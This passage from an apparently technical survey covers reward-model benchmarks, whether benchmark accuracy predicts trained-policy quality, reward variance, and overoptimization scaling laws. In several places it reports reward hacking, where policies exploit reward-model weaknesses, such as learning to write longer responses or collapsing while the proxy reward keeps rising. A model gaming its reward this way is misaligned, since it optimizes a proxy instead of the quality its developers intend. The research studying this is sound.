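| Safety | 450 | Compliance with requests that a model should decline | GPT-4o with written rubrics, then manual checks |
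| Staying on topic | 495 | Answers to a slightly altered prompt | The method of construction, without a check of every item |
| Ties | 102 | Wrong answers to questions with several right ones | Manual check |

RewardBench 2 measures several different things. A program can check some of them, such as whether a text contains the letter u. The factuality labels, however, depend on GPT-4o and a Claude model, and the team discarded about 30% of the items because the two models disagreed. If both models missed an error, the wrong label would remain in the benchmark.

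Several choices keep irrelevant differences out of the comparisons. For precise instructions, all four responses to a prompt come from the same model. Otherwise, an item might compare a good answer that breaks the constraint with a poor one that follows it, with no clear winner. The team also dropped constraints that badly damaged the writing, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet. In the safety domain, it left out categories on which developers disagree, including subjective questions and requests that treat the model as a person.

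On the factuality items, reward models were worse at detecting errors that a language model had made on its own than errors it had been asked to make. The benchmark still includes both kinds because natural errors alone would have given too few items.

In every domain except Ties, each item has one right response and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25%. The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so one prompt in Ties counts almost five times as much as one prompt about staying on topic. Scores in the smaller domains are also noisy. The precise instructions domain has 160 items, so chance alone typically moves a score near 50% by about four points. For a leading model, chance moves the overall average by about one point.

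### Scoring equally good answers

The Ties domain has prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers. Its score combines two tests. Every right answer must outscore every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers must be larger than the spread among the right ones.

Suppose a reward model gives two right answers, "red" and "green", scores of 3.0 and 2.6, and a wrong answer, "brown", 1.0. It passes both tests because it ranks the right answers above the wrong one, and the gap between "green" and "brown" (1.6) is larger than the spread between the right answers (0.4). Another model gives the same answers 5.0, 2.0 and 1.5. It also ranks them correctly, but it fails the second test because its gap is 0.5 and its spread is 3.0. In reinforcement learning with this second model, a policy could gain far more from changing "green" to "red" than from correcting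 "brown" to "green", so training would push it towards answering "red" even though "green" is also right.

Ordinary accuracy misses this fault. A scalar reward model built on Qwen3-8B averages 78.4 on RewardBench 2, above INF-ORM's 76.5, but it scores only 72.9 on Ties, compared with 86.2 for INF-ORM. Yue and colleagues left Ties out because their judge had to name a single winner, which is one reason published scores are not always comparable. Ties questions have a few short right answers, so they only roughly represent prompts with two equally good long replies.

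### Four responses instead of two

Suppose a reward model prefers the right response to a wrong one 90% of the time. On a four-response item it has to win three such comparisons. If its errors were independent, it would do so with probability

$$0.9^3 = 0.729$$

or about 73% of the time. The same skill would look 17 points worse, only because of the format.

Errors are correlated, though, because all three comparisons involve the same right response. A model that underrates this response tends to lose several comparisons at once, but it fails only one item. Random scores win half of all pairs, yet they put the right response first among four 25% of the time, rather than the 12.5% ($0.5^3$) that independent errors would give. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) measured pairwise and four-way accuracy on the same responses. Its best scalar model won 70% of the pairs and got 49% of the four-way items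 right, compared with the 34% expected from independent errors.

The format's effect also has a limit that holds for any pattern of errors. The worst case is that every lost comparison spoils a different item. If *p* is the average pairwise accuracy, then

$$1 - 3(1-p)\ \le\ \text{four-way accuracy}\ \le\ p$$

This helps to explain why leading models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. INF-ORM scored 95.0 on RewardBench and averaged 74.5 on the five four-response domains of RewardBench 2. If each RewardBench item had contained two more rejected responses, each as difficult as the first, INF-ORM would have scored between 85 and 95. It would have scored 85.7 if its errors on the three rejected responses were independent. The four-response format can therefore account for at most 10 of the 20.5 points, and probably fewer.

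At least half of INF-ORM's drop must therefore have other causes. The newer items may be harder, or overlap with training data may have inflated the older score, a possibility discussed in the section on open data. The format could matter more for weaker models. If its errors were independent, a model that scores 80% on pairs would score 51% on four-way items, a larger drop than INF-ORM's.

### Scores from 2025 to 2026

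When RewardBench 2 appeared in 2025, the best models had average scores of about 77. The main weakness was following precise instructions, where most models got fewer than half of the items right. INF-ORM and Claude Opus 4 both scored 41.9% on those items, but 96.4% and 89.5%, respectively, on safety.

In the results that Malik and colleagues published at the ICLR conference in 2026, the new leader is the Llama-based scalar model from *Skywork-Reward-V2*, with an average of 84.1. In June 2026, *Skill-RM* (2026) reported 85.0 for a judge built on Qwen3.5-27B that can consult a library of criteria, checklists and code-running tools. The judge reached 86.0 with aids made for individual items, such as reference answers. The difference between 84.1 and 85.0 is small enough to be due to chance. A bigger change is that Qwen3.5-27B scored 81.1 with a plain prompt and no library, which would have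 ranked first a year earlier. GPT-4o scores 64.9 when used the same way.

Benchmark items that test precise instructions are no longer as difficult as they were. In *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), a judge that learns its grading criteria got 81.9% of them right, against 64.1% for a Skywork scalar model. On safety, however, the judge scored 72.4% and the scalar model 96.7%. A developer who needs a reward model for one purpose will learn more from the domain scores than from the average.

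RewardBench 2 scores also barely predict RMB scores. Wang, He and colleagues list results on both benchmarks for 21 models, and the correlation is about −0.1. QRM-Gemma-2-27B scored 76.7 on RewardBench 2 but 53.4 on RMB's pairs, not far above guessing. Starling-RM-34B, which topped the first RewardBench leaderboard, had the lowest RewardBench 2 score of the 21, at 45.5, but scored 72.0 on RMB. These models are not a random sample, and some do well on both benchmarks, such as the Skywork scalar model built on Qwen3-8B (78.2 and 81.2). Even so, a claim that one reward model is better than another should include the name of the benchmark.

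### Paraphrase and variety of taste

In all the benchmarks discussed so far, the same response counts as best no matter who sends the prompt. *UXBench Pro* argues that these benchmarks mainly measure correctness or usefulness for training, not how different users experience a response. Zhou and Li built RMGAP to test whether reward models adapt when users want different things.

The benchmark starts with existing prompts for chat, writing, reasoning and safety. For each prompt, language models wrote four responses that differed in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. Another model, given all four, wrote a new prompt for each response, designed to make that response the best fit. For example, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery suits a request for a precise legal definition, while a casual, wordy one suits someone preparing a safety workshop for teenagers. Each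 new prompt was then paraphrased twice, so each of the 1,097 items has four responses and twelve prompts.

The table compares the best scalar model with two large language models that either ranked all four responses at once or graded them separately. The last column is the share of cases where all three phrasings produced the same ranking.

| Scorer | Pairs (%) | Best of four (%) | Same ranking (%) |
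|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork scalar model on Qwen3-8B | 70.0 | 49.2 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four | 69.8 | 49.3 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-235B, grading separately | 58.1 | 34.6 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four | 67.8 | 46.8 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, grading separately | 52.5 | 29.2 | 42.3 |

The scalar model and the large Qwen3 model are equally accurate, but rewording alone changes the Qwen3 model's ranking in five out of six cases. This sensitivity would not show up in accuracy measured on a single version of each prompt.

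The consistency measure is strict, because a swap between the two worst responses counts as a failure. But a reward model that ignored the user's stated preference would look perfectly consistent, because it would rank the responses the same way every time. Two DPO-trained policies come close to this. Scored by their implicit rewards, they put the right response first in only 30% and 31% of items, but both kept the same ranking more than half the time. A reward model with an explicit scoring head, trained on the same Tulu 3 family as one of the policies, got 39%.

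RMGAP's prompts state what the user wants, so the benchmark tests something close to following style instructions, which is a different problem from guessing unstated tastes. Models wrote all of its prompts and responses, and the team inspected only a fifth of the items by hand. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which evaluates reward models on personal preferences, the best general model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored no higher than 76% in any of three subject areas. The Skywork scalar model that leads the ICLR table scored between 67% and 72%. A 1-billion-parameter model from the same family scored between 62% and 71%, so a larger model helped little.

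### Testing single qualities

A preference benchmark shows whether a reward model chose the better response, but not why. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a reward model that scores a short, correct answer about mitochondria at 1.23 and a long, false one at −0.92. The model may have detected the error, or it may just score short answers higher.

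MRMBench tests what information is in the hidden state from which a scalar reward model computes its score. The reward model stays fixed, and a small linear classifier is trained to predict a label from that hidden state. The six tasks cover harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The easy version has two labels per task, such as harmful and harmless, and the hard version adds a middle one. If the classifier does well on new examples, the hidden state contains information about the quality being tested.

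The best 8-billion-parameter reward model listed averaged 79.6% on the easy version and 67.0% on the hard one. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which was not trained as a reward model, reached 75.2% on the easy version. Much of what the classifiers find was therefore already in the language model before reward training. Finding it in the hidden state also does not show that the reward depends on it.

Some of the high scores may also be uninformative. Five reward models of different families and sizes scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, most likely because their classifiers gave nearly every response the most common label. MRMBench is better suited to finding a reward model's weaknesses. For example, UltraRM-13B scored 74.5% on helpfulness but only 54.5% on harmlessness.

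### Law and research reports

General benchmarks contain few items that require professional knowledge. For *LEGALREWARDBENCH*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 pairs of responses to legal tasks at five levels: knowledge, understanding, analysis, decision and writing. The tasks range from reciting a statute to drafting an indictment. People with legal training wrote a rubric for each task from a reference answer. Rules or a language model then scored responses from about 30 models, and the team paired responses whose scores differed clearly. An annotator checked every pair, and the team kept only those where the annotator agreed with the automatic label.

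| Scorer | RewardBench 2 (%) | Legal pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | – | 86.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, prompted | – | 77.8 |
| Skywork scalar model on Qwen3-8B | 78.4 | 78.1 |
| Skywork scalar model on Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1 | 70.9 |

The top model on RewardBench 2 scored lower than a related Qwen3 model and even a prompted Qwen3-4B, which reached 74.9%. Huang and colleagues take such results as a sign that general preferences transfer poorly to law. Language is another possible cause, because the dataset is in Chinese and the two scalar models have different base models.

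Access to the reference answer raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 86.9% to 91.8% and Qwen3-14B's from 77.8% to 86.1%, so much of the difficulty is in knowing the law rather than comparing two texts. The writing tasks were an exception for some models, and GPT-4o did slightly worse on them with the reference.

Response length and label quality make the scores harder to interpret. The right responses are on average a third longer than the wrong ones, and nearly twice as long in the decision tasks, so a model could gain points just by preferring longer responses. Label quality also limits how high a meaningful score can be. In a blind recheck of 5% of the pairs, people agreed with the benchmark's label 86% of the time, excluding ties. This is about the same as Claude Opus 4.7's score without reference answers, but the recheck covered fewer than 70 pairs.

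*DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) controls for length. It compares reports, mostly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens long, by AI systems that search the web and write up what they find. The reports within each item differ in length by at most 10%, not counting web links. The items are 160 pairs, 138 sets of three and 33 sets of four. The labels come from the rubrics of two earlier benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the reports for one, and o3-mini graded them for the other. Annotators who had doctorates or were studying for them removed items on which they completely disagreed with the grader.

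Prompted language models did best. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 78.9%, and the best scalar model, Malik and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter Llama, averaged 63.8%. The Skywork model that leads on RewardBench 2 got 61.6%. Accuracy varied erratically with the number of reports compared. GPT-4.1 picked the better report in 92% of pairs but the best of three in only 60% of cases, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 82% on pairs to 91% on sets of three. In the sets of four, a single item changes the score by three percentage points.

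More candidates did not always make the task harder. The scalar Llama model was right on 66% of the pairs, 70% of the sets of three and 73% of the sets of four. But the pairs and sets contain different reports, and differences in difficulty between reports can easily outweigh the effect of the number of candidates.

The leader may also have scored higher because a larger model from the same Gemini family supplied many of the labels. This cannot explain the whole advantage of prompted models, because Qwen3-235B, whose developer supplied neither grader, averaged 77.8%, only a point behind the leader. But DeepSeek-V3 averaged 64.4%, hardly better than the best scalar model, so the ability to write out a judgement was not enough for a high score.

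## Does a higher benchmark score give a better language model?

Scoring an 8-billion-parameter reward model on RewardBench 2 takes about eight minutes. When Malik and colleagues trained policies with PPO to test how well different reward models worked in practice, each run took two days on 16 GPUs.

A developer who simply picks the reward model with the highest benchmark score is making an inference in three steps:

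1. The reward model ranks the benchmark's responses well.
2. It therefore ranks the policy's own responses well.
3. Selecting or training on its scores therefore improves the policy.

The second statement can be false when the first is true, because the benchmark's responses come from other language models and answer other prompts. The third can be false even when the second is true, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are.

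### Ten reward models with flipped labels

Testing whether a higher benchmark score gives a better language model requires many reward models, a policy optimized with each one, and a measure of true quality. Human judgements are slow to collect, so Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used a reward model as the measure of true quality. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each, and then optimized the same Llama policy against each reward model. They treated each reward model in turn as the true measure and the other nine as imperfect versions of it, which gave 90 pairs.

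For each combination they calculated how much of the possible improvement the imperfect reward model delivered:

$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

Here *J* is a policy's average true reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\pi$ is the policy optimized on the imperfect scores and $\pi^*$ is the one optimized on the true reward. If *J* is 2.0 for $\pi_0$, 2.6 for $\pi$ and 3.0 for $\pi^*$, the ratio is 0.6.

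Accuracy on RewardBench predicted this ratio moderately well, with a Spearman correlation of 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO (1 means two rankings agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated). The more accurate of two reward models gave the better policy about 83% of the time with best-of-N and 73% with PPO, as calculated from the study's Kendall rank correlations. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference to best-of-N changing the policy's output less, which makes the result easier to predict.

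The experimental conditions favored accuracy as a predictor. The ten reward models differed only in how much random noise their labels contained, so a model that was noisy on the test pairs was probably noisy everywhere. Published reward models also differ in systematic ways, such as a preference for long answers. The test pairs also used the same prompts as the optimization. When GPT-4o rewrote some of the test prompts, the correlation between accuracy and PPO results fell as the share of rewritten prompts grew. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-N results on mathematics, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on the other four categories.

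More responses per prompt made the test somewhat more informative. Using five responses instead of two raised the correlation of accuracy with best-of-N results from 0.635 to 0.656, and with PPO results from 0.642 to 0.671. But ranking five responses takes more human comparisons than ranking two. When the total number of comparisons was fixed, extra responses still helped to predict best-of-N results, though the gains shrank quickly when few comparisons were available. They made no significant difference for PPO.

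Accuracy would be enough to judge a reward model if its score were the true reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Accuracy would then determine what share of any gain in score is a gain in true reward. That share would be half at 75% accuracy and about nine tenths at 90%. In the experiments, however, reward models with similar accuracy led to different degrees of overoptimization, so their errors must have had more structure than independent noise.

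### Policies judged by human votes

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) measured quality by asking people. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has two parts. The first contains 16,038 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. The second contains 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, each with 32 responses from a single language model. A reward model therefore has to distinguish one model's right answers from its wrong ones, as it would during training.

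The study tested nine reward models that did well on RewardBench to find out which measurements predict downstream performance. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored all of them. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one in a preference pair, and another of the 16 became the rejected one. DPO training on these pairs produced nine policies, one per reward model. Over six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes on these policies and three unmodified Llama models.

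The best of the nine policies got an Arena score of 1216 and the worst 1172, a gap at which the better policy wins about 56% of votes. The starting model scored 1178. Four of the policies scored slightly lower than that, but by less than the margin of error of about 10 points. The size of the reward model did not predict policy quality well, since the worst policy was trained with the largest reward model, which has 340 billion parameters.

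Accuracy on the human preference pairs predicted the votes best. Frick and colleagues also measured how closely each reward model's ranking of the dataset's 20 chatbots matched people's ranking, but this measure had almost no relation to the votes. A reward model can rank the chatbots correctly while misjudging many of the single replies that DPO learns from. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes. All nine reward models had scored well on RewardBench, so this result concerns differences among leading models, and a very poor reward model could still be easy to spot from its score.

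Overall, the best measurements reached a correlation of 0.77 with the votes. Using a reward model's accuracy on its weakest categories of prompt, instead of its average accuracy, raised the correlation to 0.80. The paper suggests that a policy can exploit any area where its reward model is weak.

With only nine policies, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about 0.2 and 0.95. The study also compared many measurements, so the best one probably looks better than it is. The two winning reward models came from Athene, a project that four of the benchmark's authors worked on. In this form of DPO, the reward model only scores responses from the starting policy, whereas in PPO it also has to score responses from a policy that keeps changing.

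### Best-of-16 and PPO on RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues tested many more reward models and included PPO. For best-of-N, a version of Tulu 3 8B whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven test sets, which cover mathematics, coding, factual questions, instruction following and chat. Each of 113 reward models then selected the response it scored highest for each prompt. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of the responses they selected. Scores in the factuality domain were the most predictive, and scores on the mathematics items predicted results in mathematics and coding especially well.

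This result depended partly on the choice of policy. The team also tried stronger policies, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but more of the 16 responses from these policies were correct, so the reward models had less to choose between. With these policies, results on the different test sets did not correlate even with one another. The figure of 0.87 therefore applies to a fairly weak policy and to reward models with a wide range of scores.

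The team used PPO to train the same Tulu policy with each of 17 reward models. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 over nine test sets. A version trained with DPO on the Tulu preference data averaged 60.3. The best-of-16 and PPO columns in the table cover different test sets, so figures are comparable only within a column.

| Reward models | Runs | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
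| Built on Tulu, with the policy's training prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but deliberately spoiled with flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, with only Skywork prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The benchmark identifies bad reward models but hardly separates decent ones. Across the nine runs in the first row, RewardBench 2 scores differ by almost 19 points, while the resulting policies' scores differ by 1.2. In these runs, RewardBench 2 scores have a correlation of about 0.7 with best-of-16 results and about −0.3 with PPO results. Over all 17 runs, the correlation with PPO results is about 0.7, but it falls to about 0.2 without the worst reward model.

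The Llama-based reward models scored highest on RewardBench 2 and in best-of-16 sampling, but PPO with them improved the policy by at most 2.3 points. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were trained from the same Llama base model, so a difference in later training was enough to cause this shortfall. A weaker KL penalty did not remove it. Reward models whose training prompts differed from those used in PPO also did worse, but the drop was smaller. The Llama-based models also scored high on RM-Bench, PPE and the original RewardBench, so using one of those benchmarks instead would not have exposed the problem.

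It is unclear why a shared origin matters so much or how general the effect is. The experiment covered only one policy and reward models with the same tokenizer. In the experiment with human votes, a reward model from the unrelated InternLM2 family raised Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score by 26 Arena points, but that experiment used DPO, not PPO. For PPO, Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a leading reward model's training recipe to their own policy instead of downloading the finished model.

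### From test pairs to the policy's own responses

One possible cause of such failures is that a reward model judges the benchmark's responses more accurately than the policy's. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured accuracy on both, with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model as the policy and an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth. Five reward models were trained on different mixtures of preference pairs, some with responses sampled from the policy and others with responses by other models from UltraFeedback, a public dataset.

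The reward model trained only on UltraFeedback got 76.2% of the UltraFeedback pairs right but only 58.7% of the pairs from the policy. The one trained only on the policy's responses got 63.0% of the UltraFeedback pairs and 66.0% of the policy's pairs right. A benchmark made of other models' responses would therefore have ranked these two in the wrong order for this policy. Reward models with high accuracy on UltraFeedback and low accuracy on the policy's responses also tended to cause reward hacking.

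Wen and colleagues found less benefit from testing on the policy's own responses. Replacing RewardBench's responses with samples from the policy raised the correlation with PPO results from 0.610 to 0.648, but lowered the correlation with best-of-N results from 0.753 to 0.644. This is compatible with Razin and colleagues' finding. The random label noise in Wen and colleagues' reward models made them worse at judging all responses equally, so it mattered little whose responses the test contained. Razin and colleagues' reward models were trained on different kinds of response, and each was better at judging the kind it was trained on.

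The quality of the test responses made a larger difference in the flipped-label experiment. Pairs of a top-ranked and a middling response predicted PPO results best, while pairs of a middling and a poor response predicted best-of-N results best. PPO moves the policy further towards highly rated responses, so the reward model has to distinguish good responses from very good ones.

### Reward variance

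Even a reward model that ranks all of the policy's responses correctly can be slow to improve it. Razin and colleagues, who measure accuracy against the true reward, explain this with a second quantity. Reward variance is the variance of the scores over the responses that the policy gives to a prompt *x*, which equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two such responses:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

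Doubling every score quadruples the variance without changing any ranking, so variances are only comparable between reward models that use the same scale. Even on the same scale, two reward models can still differ in variance. Suppose two reward models both give scores from 0 to 1, and a policy answers the nervous speaker from the first section in one of three ways.

| Response | Policy's probability | Score from model A | Score from model B |
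|---|---|---|---|
| Kind, practical reply | About 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Blunt reply | About 50% | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Insult | One in a million | 0.00 | 0.20 |

If the kind reply is best and the insult is worst, model A ranks all three pairs correctly. Model B ranks one pair wrong because it scores the insult above the blunt reply. But nearly all of A's score range is the gap between the insult and the other two replies, and the policy almost never produces the insult.

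In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each response has its own adjustable number, called a logit, and a higher logit makes the response more likely. Training raises the logit at a rate equal to the response's probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the policy's average score. With model A the average is 0.99, so the kind reply's logit rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. With model B the average is 0.5, so the rate is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is 50 times as fast. The reward variance is about 0.0001 for A and 0.25 for B.

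The main theorem in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* extends this to language models that generate text token by token. The time *t* that training needs to raise the average reward by a given amount satisfies

$$t \ \ge\ C \cdot \Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

The variance is calculated from the reward model's scores under the starting policy $\pi_0$ and averaged over the training prompts. The factor *C* depends on the size of the desired improvement, the KL penalty, the maximum response length and properties of the network. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is 10 times as long. In the example, the minimum time is about 14 times as long for A as for B. The bound applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score.

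Razin and colleagues' proof starts from the fact that low variance makes the gradient small. A small gradient could still grow quickly during training, so they also show that the higher derivatives are small, which keeps the policy in a flat region for a long time.

A further theorem shows that, for any starting policy, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to reach a given improvement, while training with one that misranks almost every pair of responses can reach it quickly. The inaccurate model does this by scoring one good response far above all the others. A second theorem shows that one reward model can be far better than another for some policies and far worse for others. A ranking of reward models that ignores the policy can therefore be wrong for some policies, however good the benchmark's data is.

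All three theorems assume exact gradients and very small steps, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a limited sample of responses. The two theorems about choosing a reward model also treat every response as having its own logit, so learning about one response has no effect on similar ones. These two theorems prove that such reward models exist, but not that developers often encounter them. GRPO would also help in the example, because dividing by the group's standard deviation would widen A's small gap between the kind and the blunt reply, but it would widen gaps caused by noise just as much.

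Best-of-N avoids the problem because it uses only the order of the scores. With Model A, it picks the kind reply whenever the sample contains one, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this method. This may partly explain why benchmarks predict best-of-N results better than PPO results.

The experiments with the Pythia policy support the theory. In addition to five trained reward models, the team made a sixth by squeezing ArmoRM's scores together without changing their order. This model was perfectly accurate by construction, but its reward variance was only 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the others. Training with it raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate models. After one pass through the training prompts, the improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs.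 An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations cover only six reward models, one of which the team built to show the effect, so they are not grounds for expecting a negative correlation with accuracy elsewhere.

For the first couple of passes, training on some learned reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself, which had a variance of 0.26. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and could start to fall.

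High variance is not enough either. In a second experiment with four public reward models and several Pythia and Llama policies, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest increases in its own score, but the true reward did not rise to match because RM-Gemma-2B was inaccurate. The best reward model varied by policy, as the theory predicts.

### Harmful and helpful errors

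Accuracy also weights every wrong ranking equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, shows that some errors do no damage and others speed up training. An error on a response that the policy rarely gives has little effect. So does an error that leaves a response's score below the policy's average, because training does not make that response more likely.

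An error in the reward model can help training when a mediocre response is much more common than an excellent one. Suppose the true reward is 1 for an excellent response, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for a bad one, and the policy gives them 1%, 30% and 69% of the time. Its average reward is −0.44. The push towards the mediocre response is 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.37, and the push towards the excellent one is 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014. The policy therefore first learns to give the mediocre response and may keep giving it for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, only the excellent response scores above average, and training moves the policy directly towards it.

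An experiment with Qwen3-1.7B produced a similar effect. The model had to satisfy two formatting constraints in every response. When one constraint was much easier for it at the start, giving half a point for each constraint could lead it to learn only the easier one, while giving a reward only when it satisfied both led it to learn both. This did not happen for every pair of constraints, and in some cases half points worked better.

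Shang and colleagues used these ideas to build a less strict measure of accuracy, in which a wrong ranking counts as an error only if a rejected response also scores above the policy's average. They tested it with 13 public reward models and four policies from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, again treating ArmoRM's scores as the true reward. The new measure usually predicted the improvement in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative for some policies. Giving more weight to responses that the policy was likely to produce did not consistently help.

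These correlations are well below the 0.61 that Wen and colleagues found for PPO, although the team measured accuracy on the same prompts that it used for training. The most likely reason is that these correlations come from public reward models, which differ in their base model, data and score distribution, whereas Wen and colleagues compared ten copies of one model with different amounts of noise. A developer choosing between public models faces the same differences.

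### Size, length and reasons

Other recent experiments suggest that accuracy misses specific weaknesses in reward models. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, compared reward models of several sizes on one 7-billion-parameter policy. The largest reward model, with 72 billion parameters, gave the best results on the chat benchmark ArenaHard after an adjustment for style. The 7-billion-parameter reward model mainly taught the policy to write longer responses. The report found that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily mean a better policy, and that vulnerability to this kind of reward hacking mattered more than the score.

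A benchmark may predict the language model's performance better when it closely matches the intended use. *Personalized RewardBench* reports that, when the aim is to suit individual users' preferences, its scores correlate more strongly with best-of-N and PPO results than other benchmarks' scores do.

The reasons a generative reward model writes are another clue to how well it will work in training. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-14B, used as a judge, with RRM-32B, a specialized generative reward model. Their accuracies differed by at most 0.6 points on three benchmarks. Each model then supplied the rewards for training a Qwen3-8B policy in a separate run. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed, even though the reward rose steadily in both runs.

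The judges differed in their explanations. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference explanation for each benchmark item and checked whether the judges' explanations agreed with it. On the RewardBench 2 items, 37% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with a reason that did not match the reference, compared with 20% for Qwen3-14B. For example, a judge may correctly prefer the more sympathetic of two replies, but only because it contains a bulleted list, and a policy trained on such verdicts can learn to write lists.

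Lai and colleagues therefore propose counting a verdict as correct only if its reason matches too. Across the reward models they tested, this stricter score correlated with the quality of the trained policies at 0.92 to 0.96, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy. Much of that difference comes from the one collapsed run. Among the other six reward models, all built on Qwen3, the correlation with policy quality on one of the benchmarks, HelpSteer3, is about 0.8 for accuracy and about 0.9 for the stricter score. The team also trained four of those six itself, two of them specifically to give matching reasons. Checking reasons identified a reward model that would have passed on accuracy alone, but there is not yet enough evidence that it ranks ordinary reward models much better than accuracy does.

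## Combining several reward models

Overoptimization exploits the errors of a particular reward model, which other reward models may not share. An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models into one, so exploiting the errors of a single member is no longer enough to get a high score. This works better when the members make different errors.

### Gold and proxy rewards

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how overoptimization develops as optimization against a reward model increases. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project instead, which they called the gold reward model. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and used 90,000 of them to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter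 policy against each proxy, using best-of-N or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Two formulas fit the gold score *R*, measured from the starting policy's average:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized and starting policies. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the size of the early gains, and $\beta$ sets how fast they disappear. Each method has its own values for both.

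For best-of-N, the KL divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, where $N$ is the number of samples. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta = 2.5$, a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to about 1,400 samples. Drawing more samples than this makes the selected responses worse.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to *N* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to *N* = 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with quality measured by GPT-4's verdicts. A quadratic in *d* fitted about equally well, so the evidence for that formula's exact shape is weaker.

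PPO needed much more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, later calculated the largest gain possible at a given KL divergence and found that best-of-N comes close to it, while PPO and GRPO fall well short. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how hard different methods have optimized. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, PPO and best-of-N looked much more alike, and PPO reached the higher peak.

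Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so they could withstand more optimization. More data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons clearly improved the gold score, but making four passes through the same comparisons instead of one did not. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

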